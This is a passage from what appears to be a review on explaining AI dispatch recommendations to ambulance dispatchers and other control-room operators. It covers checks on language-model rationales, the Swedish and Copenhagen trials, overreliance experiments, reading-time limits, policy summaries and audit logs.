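- Every fact it cites must exist in the incident record. The software confirms that A is free and that no other free unit covers the centre.
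- Every number must match the policy's own. The 9 has to be B's travel time and the 0.5 has to be the forecast for the centre.
- Changing the cited fact must change the action. The software adds a second free ambulance in the centre and runs the policy again. The total for A falls to 4, the policy now sends A, and the rationale passes.

The second check must compare each number with the action it belongs to, not just look for it somewhere in the data. The FrozenLake explanation would have failed such a check because it gave two different risks for the same move.

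The third check catches reasons that are true but irrelevant. Suppose traffic is heavy on A's route and accounts for one of the trip's 4 minutes. The rationale "Send B. Traffic is heavy on A's route" passes the first check and contains no numbers. But when the software removes the traffic, A's total falls only from 44 to 43 and the policy still sends B, so the rationale fails the third check.

This check can also reject a true reason. If the harm from sending A is spread thinly over 20 districts, the reason can pass only if the rationale cites those districts together and the software changes them together. The checks also can't show that the record is right. If a crew has reported a change only by radio, the rationale still passes all three checks, and only the dispatcher can spot the error.

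The first two checks are simple lookups if the language model must label each claim with its source field. Otherwise the software has to interpret free text, which adds another source of mistakes. The third check's running time depends on the policy. Running a fast trained network once more would add little delay, but with a slow tree search, the check would be practical only for placement decisions or later review.

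The checks are much weaker when the language model itself makes the choice. There is no separate policy whose numbers could confirm a "40 per cent chance of a serious call". The model's answers may also vary between runs, so the third check needs repeated runs. If the model chose B in nine runs out of ten when A was the only cover, and in eight out of ten with a second ambulance in the centre, the difference would be too small to support the stated reason.

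If a rationale fails, the system can fall back on a prepared sentence filled in with the policy's figures. For routine recommendations, a service might use that sentence from the start, since it is quick to produce and won't contain an invented reason. A language model is more useful for questions nobody prepared for, such as "what if C is clear at ten past?" It can change the situation to match the question, run the policy on it, and report that the policy would then send A.

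## How operators respond to machine advice under time pressure

Researchers who test machine advice measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is what operators report about the system, usually in a questionnaire. Compliance is the share of cases in which they follow its recommendation. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right by an independent standard, and time is how long a decision takes. A dispatcher who privately doubts the system might still send ambulance B within seconds whenever the system recommends it, even on a night when its stretcher is broken. This dispatcher has low trust and complete compliance, and makes fast decisions that are only as accurate as the advice.

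The best evidence from live dispatch comes from two randomised trials, one in Sweden and one in Copenhagen. Neither trial varied whether dispatchers got an explanation, so the evidence on explanations comes mostly from laboratory experiments.

### The Swedish ambulance trial

In the MADLAD trial by Spangler and colleagues, dispatchers at two Swedish centres pressed a button to compare low-priority patients waiting for the same ambulance. In a randomly chosen half of situations, a mark then appeared beside the patient with the highest risk score. The mark was red when the model's confidence was high and orange when it was low, with the cut-off set so that each colour appeared in about half the cases. Dispatchers could click for more information before choosing. In the other half, the server calculated the scores but hid them.

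The tool predicts four stand-ins for need, such as urgent transport to hospital. The researchers judged decisions by a different stand-in, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which combines vital signs such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. A decision counted as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient with the highest NEWS, or if the patients' scores were tied. Judging both the tool and the dispatchers only by the outcomes the tool had learned to predict would have given it an unfair advantage. The tool's combined score is not fully independent of NEWS, though, because the developers weighted its four predictions to make the score behave like NEWS.

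The main analysis covered 1,245 situations involving 2,764 patients, whose median age was 77.

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 585 | 660 |
| Ambulance went first to the patient with the highest NEWS | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Ambulance went first to the patient with the highest risk score | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Median time from pressing the button to dispatch | 202 s | 96 s |

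The odds of a correct decision were 1.28 times as high with the advice (95 per cent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, where 1.00 means no effect). The result is also fragile, because the researchers had to estimate missing vital signs with a procedure that uses random numbers. They report that changing the starting number can change whether the result is significant. They had planned to collect 1,500 situations but stopped early so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis.

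Other findings make a modest benefit plausible. The improvement of 5.8 percentage points was close to the 5 points the researchers had expected from a pilot study and simulations. When they judged decisions by the outcomes the tool predicts, using only the 1,106 situations from Uppsala, the odds ratio was similar, at 1.31 (interval 1.01 to 1.72). But the trial provides no evidence about urgent calls. Nurses answer the phones in these two centres, which is unusual, and the advice might help less-trained call-takers more.

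The two groups also differed in size more than expected, but their patients were similar in age and sex, so the imbalance probably did not distort the result. Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers repeated the request when the screen showed no advice, although the software was written to give repeated requests the same treatment. If they did, some dispatchers wanted the advice, a sign of trust that a questionnaire would have missed.

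Showing the advice roughly halved the time between pressing the button and sending the ambulance. The researchers chose this analysis only after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. That interval covers only the time taken to choose a patient, which is part of the patient's whole wait. From the start of the call, the chosen patient waited a median of 29 minutes with the advice and 32 without it.

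### Overrides and the confidence indicator

Dispatchers followed the tool's advice 80.9 per cent of the time, but this overstates its influence, because dispatchers who could not see the scores chose the same patient 54.0 per cent of the time. The advice therefore changed the choice in about 27 of every 100 situations, or a little over half of those in which dispatchers would otherwise have chosen someone else.

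Spangler and colleagues found no clear change in compliance over the trial. They estimated that the odds of compliance fell by 2 per cent each month, with an interval that just includes no change. A fall of that size would more than halve the odds over 46 months, so the trial doesn't rule out that dispatchers gradually lost interest in the advice.

Dispatchers who saw the tool's advice chose a different patient in about 126 of the 660 situations. In another analysis planned after the trial, the researchers estimated that always following the tool would have raised correct decisions from 68.3 to 72.2 per cent, a gain of about 26 decisions. On this measure, the overrides reduced accuracy overall.

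This does not mean that services should discourage overrides in general. A nurse who has spoken to a patient may know about severe pain or another need that vital signs barely reflect. The protocol also required dispatchers to leave out situations where the deciding factor would be distance or circumstances such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold. In those situations, an operator is most likely to know a decisive fact that the system lacks.

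The red and orange marks were a confidence indicator, showing operators how likely a recommendation was to be right. They were informative, since the patient marked by the tool had the highest NEWS in 78.5 per cent of high-confidence situations and 67.4 per cent of low-confidence ones. Yet compliance was almost the same, at 81.7 per cent for red marks and 80.3 per cent for orange ones.

The researchers also estimated how accurate dispatchers would have been if they had followed every red mark but kept their actual choices on orange ones. In that case, 71.8 per cent of decisions would have been correct, nearly as many as with full compliance. Most of the accuracy lost by overriding the tool therefore came from the red marks. When the mark was orange, the dispatchers' choices were about as accurate as the tool's.

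Nobody knows why dispatchers did not use the colours in this way. They could not tell from two colours how large the difference in reliability was. They could also have taken a red mark to mean a sicker patient instead of higher model confidence. And they may seldom have learned what the crew found, which would have kept them from learning through experience that red marks were right more often. A label such as "right in about 8 of 10 similar cases" would avoid the first two problems, but the trial did not test one.

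An indicator can also appear only when the system has low confidence. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition for software agents that operate a simulated electricity grid. Each agent could warn the operator in advance when it had little confidence in its proposed action. Every warning used part of a limited budget representing the operator's attention, so an agent that warned constantly would soon exhaust it. An ambulance service could likewise mark only doubtful recommendations, though dispatchers might then assume that every unmarked one is safe.

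A confidence indicator shows the operator when to doubt a recommendation but not why the system made it. Every dispatcher who saw the advice had access to the extra information behind the Swedish marks, so the trial cannot show whether better explanations would have prevented the harmful overrides.

### The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that alerted dispatchers in Copenhagen to possible cardiac arrests while they were still talking to the caller. The dispatch centre serves 1.8 million people, and its nurses and paramedics answer about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Every second, the model estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. If the estimate passed a threshold, a computer randomly displayed or suppressed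 an alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately. As Hildt notes, the alert gave no reason for its advice.

Between September 2018 and December 2019, the model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned arrests that a national registry later confirmed. The model recognised 85.0 per cent of these arrests and dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent. The randomised comparison covered 654 confirmed arrests that the model had detected.

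| | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 304 of 336 (90.5%) | 296 of 318 (93.1%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 min | 1.7 min |
| Dispatcher began instructions for resuscitation | 61.9% | 64.8% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Dispatchers recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after a visible alert and, when the alert was hidden, 22 seconds after it would have appeared. Seeing the alert therefore sped up recognition only slightly, if at all.

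The trial left little room for the alert to improve recognition. Blomberg and colleagues sized it to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5 per cent of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. Their rate was high because the comparison excluded every arrest that the model had missed, and those were probably hard for people to recognise too. A standard calculation from the counts in the table gives an interval for the difference of about −2 to +7 points. The alert may have had no effect, or it may have helped dispatchers recognise a good share of the arrests they would otherwise have missed.

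### Whether the missing reasons explain the result

The lack of an explanation may have caused the disappointing result, but there are several other possible causes, the most obvious being the number of false alarms. Of the 2,581 alerts assigned for display, 2,122 (82 per cent) did not concern a confirmed arrest, while dispatchers who suspected an arrest themselves were right 56 per cent of the time. A dispatcher who had learned that most alerts were wrong had good reason to wait for the caller's next answer.

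Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac-arrest response, or about 28 for each additional arrest. This would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7 per cent. A service might accept that increase, but it would have to decide in advance and tell its dispatchers, because they can't weigh up a year's ambulance use during a call.

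Blomberg and colleagues point to insufficient training, false alarms and a lack of confidence in the model. Features of the calls may also have contributed. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015), a study from the same Copenhagen service, lists obstacles found in earlier research, including the caller's emotional state, descriptions that suggest signs of life, and agonal breathing, the gasps that can continue after the heart has stopped. An alert doesn't remove these obstacles, because the dispatcher still has to find out from a frightened caller whether the patient is breathing normally.

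An alert that showed the caller's words, such as "he's snoring", could help the dispatcher ask the right question, but the model would still raise just as many false alarms.

The Swedish result is also evidence that missing reasons alone don't explain the Copenhagen result. The mark beside a patient's name changed many decisions, even though it also gave no reason unless the dispatcher clicked for more. But Swedish dispatchers had asked for the advice and had to choose one of the patients anyway, so following it required no extra ambulance. The Copenhagen alert arrived unrequested, was usually wrong and called for an additional response. Any of these differences could explain why the effects differed. To isolate the role of explanation, a trial in Copenhagen would need a third group whose alerts included the words that triggered them.

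### Timed experiments with logic puzzles

Laboratory experiments can control how often the advice is wrong and how much time people have. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by applying rules shown on the screen. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an inferior one that still worked 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20 per cent. Each recommendation came with a short reason, an intermediate symptom that participants could check against the rules.

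Some participants saw the advice together with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. To create time pressure, a timer counted down 60 seconds for each alien. It turned red when the minute was up, but participants could continue.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance was measured as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants accepted. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, overreliance was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them, which was not a significant difference. However, participants tended to keep hurrying after the timer was removed, which made the timed and untimed blocks harder to compare.

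For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues therefore gave each of 316 new participants a single 20-minute session, either with timers or without.

| Advice | Timers | Accuracy | Time per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 s | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 s | – |
| With the puzzle | No | 0.77 | 76 s | 0.41 |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 0.74 | 41 s | 0.59 |
| After a first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 s | 0.36 |
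| After a first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 s | 0.44 |

Time pressure significantly increased overreliance among people who saw the advice with the puzzle. With timers running, they were also faster and accepted more bad recommendations than people who had to answer before seeing the advice, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Most recommendations were good, so for a person who accepts nearly all of them, the gains from the good ones offset the losses from the bad ones. A service that recorded only accuracy and time would prefer to show the advice immediately and would not notice that its dispatchers had become worse at catching the system's mistakes.

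Participants who overrelied on the AI, accepting many of its bad recommendations, in the first half of the session usually did so in the second half as well. The half of participants who overrelied least did better than both the AI and the people without advice, while the other half generally did no better than the AI alone. In an exploratory analysis, overreliant participants under time pressure solved 70 per cent of the hard puzzles when they had to answer before seeing the advice, compared with 55 per cent when the advice came with the puzzle.

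These results do not transfer directly to dispatch. The participants had no professional experience, and everything they needed was on the screen, whereas a dispatcher often relies on something heard over the radio. Even the fastest group took 41 seconds per puzzle, several times as long as a dispatcher typically needs to send a unit. Every recommendation also came with a reason, so the experiments do not show whether or how the reasons affected overreliance.

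### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) compared recommendations with and without explanations. In five studies, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the recommended exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

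The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium-sized mazes, but in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, participants who saw it accepted fewer wrong exits. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by how much easier it is to check an answer than to work it out. The path saves little effort in a small maze, where people can quickly find the exit without help, but following a coloured line is far easier than solving a large maze.

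The form of the explanation mattered too. When the same path appeared as a list of words ("left, up, right"), participants overrelied about as much as those who saw only the recommended exit. In a small exploratory test where the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. Raising the reward for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, so participants were able to check more carefully when the reward was higher.

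Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking a machine's advice against what they stand to gain. Time pressure makes each second spent checking a greater sacrifice, which fits the rise in overreliance that Swaroop and colleagues measured. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that an explanation has to be even easier to check during an emergency than in a quiet office, though neither set varied both time pressure and the effort of checking.

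For the two ambulances, the dispatcher can quickly check "A is the only cover for the centre" by looking at the map, whereas a list of small effects in 20 districts would take longer to check. Staff at the Welsh hub similarly said they wanted answers that were short and easy to challenge.

But the mazes were a favourable test because a wrong recommendation always came with a visibly wrong explanation. In dispatch, the explanation about the centre can be true even when B has a broken stretcher. A dispatcher who confirms that explanation on the map may then feel more confident about sending B.

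### Air traffic controllers and grid operators

Recent studies with professional operators are more realistic, but they measure less. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked air traffic controllers to think aloud while they watched two computer agents control a simulated sector. Hawk follows written rules, and Falcon plans the routes of all the aircraft together. For any aircraft, the display highlighted the other aircraft that limited what it could safely do. For Falcon, it also showed the planned routes.

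The highlighting let controllers diagnose mistakes. In one case, Hawk treated a faster aircraft as a danger to the one ahead. The controllers saw that the faster aircraft was catching up at only 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. They found Falcon's complete plans useful but hard to take in.

Understanding an agent did not necessarily make controllers trust it. Their opinion of it fell when they saw it repeatedly fail to plan early for a pair of aircraft, and they could distrust an agent that was safe but did not meet their standards of good controlling. This is reasonable, since a good explanation of a poor agent should lower trust, and it shows why a rise in trust is a poor measure of an explanation. Procter and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. The controllers only watched, so the study did not measure compliance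 or whether the display would improve or speed up their own decisions.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a test of GridOptions, a tool already in use at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. GridOptions predicts overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and suggests several ways to relieve them, with evidence for and against each. All eight senior operators who use the tool tested it in the control room. They completed every task, although four needed some help, and their average score for trust in AI was a moderate 69 out of 100. Three operators also rated workload and usability, and gave the tool nearly perfect scores for both.

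These scores show that operators can work the tool, but not whether it improves their decisions. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks included no poor recommendations and no stressful situations, so the study could not measure overreliance. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) used think-aloud sessions at TenneT and found that operators have the most time when forecasts are least certain. As an overload approaches, the forecast improves but the time to act runs out. The tool is meant for planning, and an operator who calmly compares options for tomorrow might treat advice very differently during a sudden outage.

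Other studies rely on even weaker evidence. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a network to steer one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. Bar charts show how sensitive the network's highest expected return is to each input, such as the heading or the distance to the target. The researchers present the charts as a way to increase trust, but their experiments did not involve controllers.

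Even when researchers test people, a gain in one outcome may not extend to another. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants who received explanations of a learned agent reported significantly more trust and less mental effort than those who did not, but they took about as long. A developer could truthfully advertise such an explanation as trusted and easy to use even if it saved a dispatcher no time.

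### Separating the explanation from the recommendation

To show that an explanation helps, a trial must give some operators the same recommendation without it. Comparing explained advice with no advice mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice itself. A trial that compares two explanations, as the ADESSE study did, can't show whether either was better than none.

The trial must also include wrong recommendations and count them separately. Suppose a system chooses between two ambulances 100 times, and 80 of its recommendations are right and 20 are wrong. An operator who rejects a recommendation sends the other ambulance. The invented results below show how two explanations could both improve accuracy for different reasons.

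| What operators see | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Compliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68 |
| With a persuasive explanation | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 95% | 77 |
| With an explanation that exposes errors | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% | 84 |

The persuasive explanation makes operators accept almost every recommendation. Accuracy rises because most of the advice is good, but operators are no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The service could have got 80 correct decisions by ordering them to obey the system. The other explanation leaves compliance unchanged but leads to 84 correct decisions, more than the system would achieve alone or the operators would achieve without the explanation. A service that tracked only compliance would conclude that this explanation had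 no effect.

The 80 correct decisions under full compliance are therefore a second benchmark, besides the recommendation alone. The Swedish dispatchers made 68.3 per cent of their decisions correctly, compared with an estimated 72.2 per cent for full compliance. An explanation that merely persuaded them to follow the tool might have closed that gap, but only one that helped them choose which advice to reject could have raised them above 72.2 per cent.

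Another group could receive a dummy explanation of the same length but unrelated to the decision, such as the remark about traffic on A's route. If the dummy explanation changed operators' decisions as much as the faithful rationale did, the effect would come from seeing a reason on the screen, whatever its content. This test belongs in a simulator, since no service should give false reasons to dispatchers handling real calls.

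Simulators also make it quicker to collect enough cases. By a standard formula, a trial needs nearly 1,400 cases in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 65 to 70 per cent. The Swedish trial ran for almost four years and analysed 1,245 cases in both groups combined. Adding an explanation would probably change decisions less than adding the recommendation itself, so a live trial of explanations would have to be larger still. In a simulator, each dispatcher could handle dozens of cases in a day.

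Control-room researchers already use experimental designs suited to testing explanations. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulated chemical plant in which four groups of 23 people, mostly engineering students, worked with different levels of support, from a basic alarm display to an AI assistant. A similar experiment could add a level at which the assistant also gives reasons for its advice. According to CORDIS, the EU's portal for research results, AI4REALNET, a European project on electricity grids, railways and air traffic, has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, covering trust, workload and simulated failures.

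For ambulance allocation, the researchers would also need to know which decision was right, although that depends on calls that have not yet come in. They could use the simulator's estimates, by which sending B is right in the standard case (13 expected weighted minutes against 44). They could then introduce facts that the system doesn't have. In some cases, a crew would report by radio that a third ambulance is about to cover the centre, which makes A the better choice. In others, B's stretcher would be broken. If the rationale "A is the only cover for the centre" helped, dispatchers who saw it would correct the first kind of error more often than those who saw only "Send B", without rejecting more good recommendations. They would probably be no better at correcting the stretcher error unless the display also showed the system's assumptions about B.

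## Explaining before, during and after the incident

An explanation that helps a dispatcher when calls are few may harm a patient if reading it delays an ambulance. A service therefore has to decide what to explain before an incident, what to show during it and what to leave until afterwards. It can start by working out how much time an operator has for reading.

### A limit on reading time

Suppose the dispatcher follows the recommendation unless the explanation reveals a mistake, and no ambulance leaves until the dispatcher has finished reading. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d the chance that reading reveals the mistake, and M the minutes of delay a wrong choice costs. Reading prevents a mistake in a share p × d of cases and saves M minutes each time, but it delays every case by the reading time t. It pays only if

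p × d × M > t

With p = 0.2, d = 0.3 and M = 5, the limit is 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds. Most people could read about 70 words in that time, but the dispatcher also has to check the explanation against the map, so a sentence or two is more realistic.

A service can raise the limit by showing explanations only where recommendations are more often wrong. If p is 0.4 in those cases, the limit is 36 seconds. If p is instead the Swedish tool's error rate, and d and M are unchanged, the limit is 19 seconds at high confidence (an error rate of 21.5 per cent) and 29 seconds at low confidence (32.6 per cent).

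Of the three numbers, d is the hardest to estimate. The timed alien puzzles that Swaroop and colleagues used give a rough idea of what extra seconds can achieve. Answering before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer and, judging by the fall in overreliance, prevented a bad choice in about 6 per cent of puzzles. If the puzzles were patients, those 14 seconds would be worthwhile only if a bad choice did at least as much harm as a delay of about four minutes. However, the comparison measures the effect of answering first rather than the effect of reading.

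### Where the limit fails

The calculation assumes that nobody else is waiting. If a second caller of equal urgency is waiting, each second of reading delays both callers, and the limit falls from 18 seconds to 9. If the dispatcher is reading about a low-priority call while a life-threatening one waits, each minute of reading adds 11 weighted minutes of delay, and the limit falls to under 2 seconds.

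It also assumes that an explanation never talks a dispatcher out of good advice. Let f be the chance that reading leads the dispatcher to reject a correct recommendation, and suppose this mistake also costs M minutes. The condition becomes

[p × d − (1 − p) × f] × M > t

The limit falls to 6 seconds when f is 5 per cent and to zero when f is 7.5 per cent, at which point reading is never worthwhile. Overrides in the Swedish trial appeared to reduce accuracy overall, so a service shouldn't assume that f is negligible.

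Harm may not be proportional to delay. If a patient deteriorates faster with every minute, a mistake that delays care by five minutes does more than five times the harm of a one-minute delay, so the limit is longer. The limit is shorter if most of the harm happens in the first few minutes.

A dispatcher can read an explanation without delaying the response by alerting B's crew first and reading while they walk to the vehicle, provided the decision is still easy to reverse. But even a short explanation is useless if it can't help the dispatcher notice the mistake. For example, "A is the only cover for the centre" can't show that the service has misgraded the caller, so d is zero for that mistake. The dispatcher would do better to use that time to ask the caller another question.

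### Agreeing priorities and rehearsing

Operators have less to read during an incident if they already know the rules behind a recommendation. A service can agree beforehand how much more a minute of delay counts for a life-threatening call than for other calls, which calls always get the nearest unit, and how much longer other callers may wait. One rule might be that a low-priority caller may wait up to six extra minutes if this keeps the last ambulance in a busy area. Sending B adds five minutes, which the rule allows, so the screen only has to show that the rule applies. Dispatchers and the medical director can debate the six-minute limit at a meeting, when no caller is waiting.

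Dispatchers can then rehearse with simulated cases, mainly ones where the policy departs from the nearest-unit rule. They predict what the policy will do, see its choice and read the explanation. Some of the recommendations should be wrong because the system lacks a fact, such as B's broken stretcher. If the recommendations are always right, dispatchers mainly learn to accept them.

### Summaries of a policy's behaviour

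Nobody can review what a policy does in every possible situation, so researchers select a few that show its character. Saulières distinguishes summaries made of individual critical states from those made of short sequences, which also show what happened before and after. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, count a state as critical if acting at random would be much worse than choosing the best action. In terms of expected cost, the measure is:

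importance(s) = average of C(s, a) over all actions − lowest C(s, a)

For the two ambulances, the average of 44 and 13 is 28.5, so the importance is 15.5. On the quiet morning, when the totals are 11 and 10, the importance is 0.5. A summary would include only the first case.

On its own, this measure would fill a dispatch summary with obvious cases. A cardiac arrest beside A's station scores very high because sending a distant ambulance would be a terrible choice, but every dispatcher already knows to send A. A more useful summary would select the highest-scoring cases from those where the policy does not send the nearest unit.

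Huang and colleagues tested critical states on 60 people, using two learned policies for steering a car on a simulated motorway. One policy had trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. Their crash rates were similar, but the less-trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. The program ran each policy for 10,000 time steps, sorted the most critical tenth of the states into ten groups by similarity, and showed some participants the most critical state from each group. Other participants saw a one-minute recording or ten randomly chosen states.

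Participants then judged whether they would take control in various traffic situations. Those who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups did not distinguish significantly between the policies. But people who had seen the critical states were also less inclined than the others to take control from either policy, so the summary raised trust in the worse policy too.

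People notice a mistake in a summary more easily than an omission. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 72 people judged policies for the video game Pong. Trust fell sharply when the summary contained a wrong action, but not when it left out an important situation. If a dispatch policy takes no account of misgraded calls, its summary would not include any, and dispatchers might well not notice.

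*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* compared summaries of important states with summaries of randomly sampled ones. Participants had to work out a policy's priorities, such as whether a driving policy gave more weight to speed or to staying in the right-hand lane. Summaries of important states helped the 159 people who judged Pac-Man agents but made no significant difference for the 127 who judged driving agents. Bar charts that split the expected return by type of reward helped both groups. Combining summaries with charts was no better overall than charts alone, though it seemed to help when two priorities were nearly equal. Participants given the charts did better but were no more satisfied with them than others were with video summaries.

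Ambulances work as a team, so a separate summary for each vehicle can mislead. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) summarises a team's work in one diagram. Each node is a task labelled with the robots that completed it, and an arrow runs from one task to another if the first had to come before the second. Tasks without a path of arrows between them could have happened in either order. In a simulated search and rescue with nine robots and seven tasks, the diagram had 8 nodes, while separate graphs for each robot had 534 in total.

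Twenty people answered questions such as which robots were most likely to complete a task. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summary and 3.1 with the separate graphs. No group worked without a summary, so the study doesn't show how much either helped. Each diagram covers only one run, and in the nine-robot test all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so the display for participants listed the three most frequent plans and how likely each was.

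Written explanations can also help people to predict what a policy will do. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, trained a decision tree to imitate an agent and gave a language model the branch that led to the agent's action. Participants predicted the agent's next actions more accurately with the resulting explanations, and found them about as helpful as a human expert's. However, they struggled to spot invented facts. The branch didn't always help the language model to predict actions. For one type of rescue agent pursuing a short-term goal, the model predicted the next action correctly in 40 per cent of cases with the branch and 65 per cent without it.

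In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found that people reconstruct a policy from example decisions in different ways depending on the context, and that choosing examples to suit the way they do so can improve their predictions. A dispatcher who compares the present call with similar ones may need typical cases, while a medical director who wants to infer the policy's aims may learn more from cases where those aims conflict.

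A service should test its own summary by asking dispatchers to predict the policy's choices in new cases. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) calls for such measures because ratings of confidence or understanding record only opinions.

### One line on the screen

If dispatchers know the policy's priorities, the display can be brief during an incident. When the policy recommends the nearest unit, its name is enough. When it recommends another unit, the screen should add the deciding reason: "Send B, 9 min. A (4 min) is the only cover for the centre." A button could open the details, such as how quiet the centre would have to be for A to be the better choice, and when B last reported its status.

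Explaining only the recommendations that depart from the nearest-unit rule saves reading time, but it raises the chance of catching an error only if those recommendations are wrong more often than the others. The nearest unit can also have a broken stretcher, so the screen should always show the system's record of the recommended unit.

Selective display may also change how much people rely on a system. For some participants, Swaroop and colleagues randomly varied whether each puzzle came with immediate advice, advice after a first answer or no advice. Without timers, these participants accepted more of the bad immediate recommendations than people who got immediate advice on every puzzle. With timers, there was no significant difference. The experiment withheld the whole recommendation, so nobody knows whether withholding only the explanation has a similar effect.

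Some operators may do better if they decide before seeing the system's advice, and others if they see it immediately. Under time pressure, answering first helped participants who relied too much on the advice with hard puzzles, but the others were about as accurate and took less time when they saw the advice immediately. A service could use results from rehearsals to decide which dispatchers should make their own choice first, though staff might object to software that treats them differently.

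More information doesn't always take longer to use. In a second study by Boggess and colleagues, 21 people received explanations of what a rescue team would do. The fuller version separated conditions that must hold ("task A must be completed") from those that may be needed ("task B may need to be completed"). Participants made more correct predictions with this version than with one that listed only definite conditions, and they took no longer. However, response time is only a rough guide to workload, and the participants were answering a survey, not handling calls.

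The explanation should also not change while the dispatcher is reading it. The researchers who studied the driving and Pac-Man policies used still images for their bar charts, partly because an earlier study had suggested that such details are hard to take in during a video. If a policy recalculates every second, the display could keep showing the explanation for the current recommendation and mark it as outdated when the recommendation changes.

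Finally, the service has to decide what happens if nobody responds. For a life-threatening call, the obvious default is to send the nearest suitable unit immediately. For a low-priority call, the software could wait 30 seconds and then send the recommended unit if it meets the agreed limits, or alert a second dispatcher if it doesn't. The log should record "no response" rather than acceptance, because otherwise a busy shift would look like one in which dispatchers agreed with everything.

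### What to store for a replay

After the incident, reading time is no longer scarce, but the information may be. The EU AI Act requires automatic logs without prescribing their contents for dispatch, so services and developers have to work out what a reviewer will need. For the two ambulances, a record could contain:

| Stored item | Example | Use in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the policy received them | B 9 minutes away, position 40 seconds old; 0.5 life-threatening calls expected in the centre | Finding missing or outdated facts |
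| Versions of the policy, forecast and weights | Policy 3.2, forecast of 18.00, ten-to-one weighting | Running the same software again |
| Alternatives and their expected costs | A 44, B 13 | Seeing how close the decision was |
| Rationale shown, and whether the dispatcher opened the details | "A is the only cover for the centre"; details not opened | Comparing what the dispatcher read with what determined the choice |
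| Operator's action and its time | Accepted after 11 seconds | Distinguishing a decision from a default |

Rerunning a past decision requires the inputs the policy used at the time. If a crew's status arrived two minutes late, a corrected record would make the recommendation look inexplicable. An online planner that simulates random futures also needs its random seed, the number that determines which futures it draws, or a second run may recommend a different ambulance. The service also has to keep old versions of the software working. It can test all this by replaying a few of the previous day's decisions every night and checking that the recommendations match.

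A replay reproduces the policy's choice but not everything the dispatcher knew. If the dispatcher overrides a recommendation because of a radio message, they can record the missing fact in a second by tapping a reason such as "vehicle fault" or "unit about to clear".

### After-action review

Armed forces and emergency services use after-action reviews to learn from operations and exercises. The participants discuss what should have happened, what did happen, why the two differed and what to change. AAR/AI, a version for learned agents, adds a prediction. Reviewers write down what they expect the agent to do, watch what it does, and only then use explanations to work out why. The written prediction helps because people who have seen a choice and a good reason for it can easily believe they would have expected it.

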